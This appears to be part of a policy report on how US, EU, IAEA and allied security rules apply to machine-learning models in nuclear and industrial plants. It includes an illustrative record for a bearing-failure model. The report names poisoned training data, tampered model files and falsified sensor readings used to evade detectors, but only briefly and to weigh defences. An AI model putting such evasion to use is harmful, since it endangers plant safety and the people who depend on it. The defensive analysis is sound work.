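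Reactors designed to run with few staff would leave fewer chances for someone to hear a strange noise from a pump or question a forecast. Hahn and colleagues see a possible use for autonomous control in remote communities, where help may be hours away. Some developers still want people involved. The programme for *Me, Myself, and AI*, a 2026 NRC conference session, lists a talk by the chief engineer of Westinghouse's eVinci microreactor on how keeping a human in the loop allows faster deployment.

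Many of these reactors would rely on passive safety, which uses effects such as gravity and natural circulation to cool the core without pumps or commands. Hahn and colleagues suggest that this may be the only way to make digital twins acceptable in nuclear plants, because false readings cannot disable these effects. Passive safety could protect the public even if an attacker controlled every model on the site, but it would not keep the power on. A remote town in winter would still need another source of electricity while engineers worked out whether they could trust the reactor's models again.

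## What regulators and security agencies require

An operator who wants to install a learned model in a nuclear plant has to satisfy the regulator as well as its own engineers. Most of the rules are older than the models. Idaho National Laboratory (2020) noted that none of the many cyber security standards explicitly addressed the particular weaknesses of AI. Several newer texts do, but most are only advice. A US plant can therefore comply with every binding rule without testing whether a false reading would make its model produce a wrong output.

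### The US rule covers digital systems in general

The main US rule is section 73.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.54). Since 2009 it has required power reactor operators to protect digital systems associated with safety, security and emergency preparedness. Operators must protect these systems against attacks that would damage the integrity or confidentiality of data or software, block access to systems, or disrupt their operation. Each operator must carry out a cybersecurity plan that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has approved (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2026).

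Operators usually base the plan on a template, such as Regulatory Guide 5.71, the NRC guide with the five security levels, or NEI 08-09, from the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute. Neither template is binding in itself, but an operator must carry out any measure it copies into its approved plan.

The rule has no separate requirements for machine-learning models. A model is software and its training records are data, so the duty to protect integrity can apply to both, depending on what the model does. The rule would clearly cover a model that controls feedwater. It is less clear whether it covers a model on the office network that predicts when a pump bearing will fail. The pump may have a safety function, and the rule also covers support systems whose compromise would harm such a function, but the model only advises the people who schedule repairs.

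Where the rule applies, the guide's controls on access, removable media, configuration changes and suppliers make it harder to tamper with a model file or an archive. They set no limit on how far a false reading may shift a forecast.

### Changes proposed in 2026

The NRC plans to relax its security rules, following a May 2025 executive order to reduce unnecessary burdens. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published on 26 June, would cut about 19% of the controls in Regulatory Guide 5.71. The NRC aims to focus on safety and security rather than general cyber hygiene, and to give operators credit for good practices they already follow. NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) lists the new version of the guide as Revision 2.

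New applicants under the older licensing rules could also choose between section 73.54 and section 73.110, which the NRC wrote for a wider range of reactor technologies. Section 73.110 bases the level of protection on the consequences of an attack. The same model might therefore need less protection at a small reactor with passive cooling than at a large one.

The proposal would also abolish the separate system for reporting cyber events. No operator has ever filed a report under it, because operators have used the ordinary safety and security reports instead. Operators would then report cyber events only through those ordinary reports, choosing between them according to which function the attack affected. A corrupted model might never appear in either type of report if nobody followed its bad advice.

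The proposal's cybersecurity passage adds no requirement for AI. In slides from 2026, NRC staff list AI and autonomous operations under "Preparing for the Future". The public comment period closed on 27 July. Operators would have 180 days to comply after the final rule is published. The NRC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, so the 2009 rule and the 2023 version of the guide still apply.

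### The EU AI Act names the attacks

The EU AI Act is binding and deals specifically with learned models. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 15 requires suppliers of these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make the model err. Researchers have tried these poisoning, model-file and evasion attacks on plant models.

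The EU AI Act counts only some plant models as safety components. Its preamble describes a safety component as something that directly protects the infrastructure, people or property, such as a system that monitors water pressure, and excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. A learned detector that looks only for intruders would therefore not qualify, even though evading such detectors is one of the best-studied attacks. A model that forecasts maintenance would probably not qualify either. Suppliers can also argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example if it only prepares material for a person to assess.

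These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for uses of this kind, largely because the supporting technical standards were late. Those standards matter because the Act sets no figure for accuracy or resistance to attack.

### What three nuclear regulators advise

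*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) is a joint paper by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the NRC. It carries a disclaimer that it is neither a requirement nor guidance. If one of the three countries approves a system, the others do not have to accept it.

The paper classifies AI systems by how much their failure would affect safety or security and by how autonomous they are. When failure would be serious, the safeguards depend largely on whether someone can check the output in time. Engineers who use AI to help design or maintain a safety system have time to check its work, so the regulators want a robust check. There may be no time to check the output of an AI control algorithm, so either the AI must work properly or sturdier equipment must limit the damage.

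The regulators also warn that a low-risk use can have serious effects. In their example, an AI system looks for turbine maintenance tasks that the plant could do less often. The turbine then trips more often, the reactor trips with it, and the protection system has to act more frequently.

The regulators state that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail, and that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of safety. Engineers who estimate how often a plant's protection will fail therefore have no defensible probability to enter for a learned model. The cautious choice is to enter 1, which assumes that the model fails whenever the plant needs it, and to rely on other equipment. The regulators similarly recommend using the simplest suitable technology, limiting the model's inputs and outputs with conventional software,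 and keeping independent layers of protection.

The paper gives less guidance on security. The regulators suggest monitoring for attempts to manipulate the model and note that an attacker could use the model's training data against it. They say that demonstrating security may require new approaches, but do not describe any. They think AI-specific standards for the nuclear industry are unlikely in the near future. They suggest that, in the meantime, an operator compare existing standards with the features of its AI system and find a way to manage each gap.

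### IAEA guidance and research

The IAEA's security guidance is advice to governments, which decide what to make binding. *Computer Security of Instrumentation and Control Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2018) is the most relevant guide, and *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* (2021) is broader. Both cover computer-based systems in general. The 2018 guide covers the entire life of a control system, so an operator could reasonably extend it to the computers a supplier uses to train a model.

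On 30 April 2025, the IAEA approved a research project, *Enhancing Computer Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Technologies*, to identify the main vulnerabilities of AI in nuclear facilities and develop protections, assessment tools and training. The project also aims to make plants and governments "informed consumers" of AI. Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities* gave 30 November 2025 as the deadline for research proposals, so substantial results may not appear for some time.

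An earlier IAEA project, with representatives of 13 countries, included the use of AI to detect cyberattacks. The new project also covers how to protect AI itself. The IAEA held a conference on nuclear computer security in May 2026 too, but research projects and conferences do not create duties for plants.

### The December 2025 principles

The most practical advice is a set of voluntary principles from CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and their partners. Before any technical measures, the agencies advise operators to ask whether an established technology would do the job without AI.

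If a plant uses AI, the agencies prefer that it push data out of the control network, so that the AI system needs no standing connection into it. An intermediary can pass on only the values or summaries that the model needs. Data bound for the business network should travel one way, through a holding area that keeps an audit record. For example, a model that monitors bearings might receive hourly vibration averages instead of the plant's whole archive. A thief would then have less data for rehearsing an attack, though neither a data diode nor a holding area can detect a false average.

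The agencies advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. If a model only gives advice, its recommendations can go through the plant's existing process for approving changes. If AI updates control logic, the plant should add points at which a person steps in, triggered, for example, by a safety threshold or a reading from a different sensor. Staff should practise checking the model against other evidence, including what they can see, hear and feel.

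Every AI-enabled process also needs a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. The operator should decide in advance how poor the model's output must be before the plant switches, and incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the model.

The agencies say testing should start on equipment built for the purpose, move to realistic systems that are not in use, and only then reach the running plant. They want operators to add adversarial inputs and data poisoning to their lists of threats, and to hire or train people to attack the AI system regularly (red teaming). They do not specify how many readings the testers may falsify or whether the testers should know how the defences work. A plant could therefore run a weak test against a fixed attack and still follow the advice.

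The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. Their stated reason is that these models can be unreliable and produce plausible falsehoods, so the advice would stand even if developers solved prompt injection. But the agencies do not define a safety decision, so it is unclear whether ranking defect reports counts as one.

Operators should also demand contracts that require suppliers to disclose which AI features a product contains and where the models run, let the operator switch those features off, and state whether the supplier may train on the plant's data. Suppliers should warn customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice. These demands are useful because some control equipment now comes with built-in AI that the operator may not have asked for.

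The agencies recommend continually refining models with new plant data, which is safe only if someone checks the records first. Their advice also includes a fictional assessment of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The assessment sets precise business targets, such as 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but requires only that false alarms be "rare". The only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early. Missing a failure would usually cost far more, and an attacker would be more likely to want that error.

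### Zero trust

Under zero trust, network operators assume an intruder may already be inside, so they keep checking users, devices and messages instead of trusting whatever is behind the boundary. On 8 October 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued advice on applying zero trust to operational technology (OT), mainly for military networks, national security systems and defence contractors. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* reports that the announcement set no deadline and that older equipment may not support the necessary controls. According to ExecutiveGov, the NSA also warns that adding AI to OT brings new risks and openings for attack.

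CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), published in April with other US departments, fits civilian plants more closely. According to the summary in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security*, it recommends dividing networks into small segments. Where old equipment cannot support modern controls, it recommends closer monitoring and strict access policies instead.

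Zero trust addresses a weakness of isolated plants, where a contractor's laptop may face few restrictions once it is inside. Dividing the network into segments would also limit how many readings one intruder can falsify, which tends to make an attack harder to hide. But the checks establish only who sent a message and whether they were allowed to, so they would accept a reading from a genuine thermometer that someone has heated.

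Advice about training data is more specific to models. In 2025 the NSA and its partners recommended tracking where AI data come from, signing the data digitally and using trusted computers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026).

An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which affects searches for newer US documents. The new term covers the same technologies, so it could apply to a small model that monitors a pump.

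### Where the texts agree and what they leave open

| Text | Legal force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 73.54 | Binding on US power reactors | Digital systems in general |
| Regulatory Guide 5.71 | Optional, but measures in an approved plan are binding | Digital systems in general |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding, with the start postponed to December 2027 | Poisoning, tampered components and evasion, for listed uses |
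| IAEA computer security guides | Advice to governments | Computer-based systems in general |
| Paper by the three nuclear regulators | None | AI in nuclear uses, mainly its safety |
| Principles from CISA and partners | Voluntary | AI in OT, including attacks on models |
| NSA zero-trust advice | Advice, mainly for defence networks | Access to OT, with a warning about AI |

In their documents on AI, the regulators and security agencies all call for human oversight, monitoring after installation and records of how the system works. They also agree that a plant should be able to carry on safely when a model fails. The agencies present human oversight mainly as a benefit, while the regulators warn that people may come to trust a system that is usually right and stop being an effective backup. The experiments on automated advice support the regulators' warning.

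None of the texts specifies how many false readings a model under attack must withstand, how large an error is acceptable, or how many false alarms a detector may raise. A single figure for every plant would make little sense, since an error of 5 °C may be harmless in one pipe and dangerous in another. Regulators could instead require each operator to set its own figures, justify them and test against them, but so far they have not.

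An operator can work out a numerical requirement from the physical consequences. Suppose a model has to warn of a bearing failure 30 days ahead, and the plant needs 21 days to obtain and fit a new bearing. The warning can then be up to nine days late. The operator could require that an attacker who controls two sensors cannot delay the warning by more than nine days without setting off another alarm. Testers can check that requirement, and an inspector can ask why the operator chose two sensors instead of four.

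### The records for one model

The table shows what a careful operator might record for this bearing model, assuming the model runs in the office on data exported through a diode. The details are invented, but the headings draw on the regulators' paper and the December 2025 principles.

| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Predict bearing failures in a feedwater pump; planners decide on repairs |
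| Reason for using a model | A fixed vibration limit gives only five days' warning |
| Legal status | Whether the pump supports a safety function, and so whether 10 CFR 73.54 applies |
| Origin | Supplier, base model, training data, and the hash of the tested file |
| Inputs | Sensors used, route out of the plant, and everyone who can change the archive |
| Tests | Missed failures and false alarms on ordinary data; longest delay with two false sensors |
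| Human check | A monthly reading with a hand-held instrument, taken before the technician sees the forecast |
| Fallback | Replacement at fixed intervals if the forecast and the hand-held reading disagree twice |
| Changes | Who approves retraining, and which older version the new one must be compared with |

Much of this is optional for a US plant. If section 73.54 applies, the operator must carry out the general controls in its plan, which would cover access to the model and changes to its file. The rule does not specifically require the test with two false sensors. In the EU, the supplier of a high-risk system will have to describe its cybersecurity measures in technical documents and keep those documents for ten years, but a maintenance model may not count as high-risk.

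The operator also has to decide how long to keep logs of the model's inputs and outputs. The December 2025 principles recommend logging both but set no retention period. The EU AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Six months could be too short for an attack through training data, whose effects may appear more than a year later.
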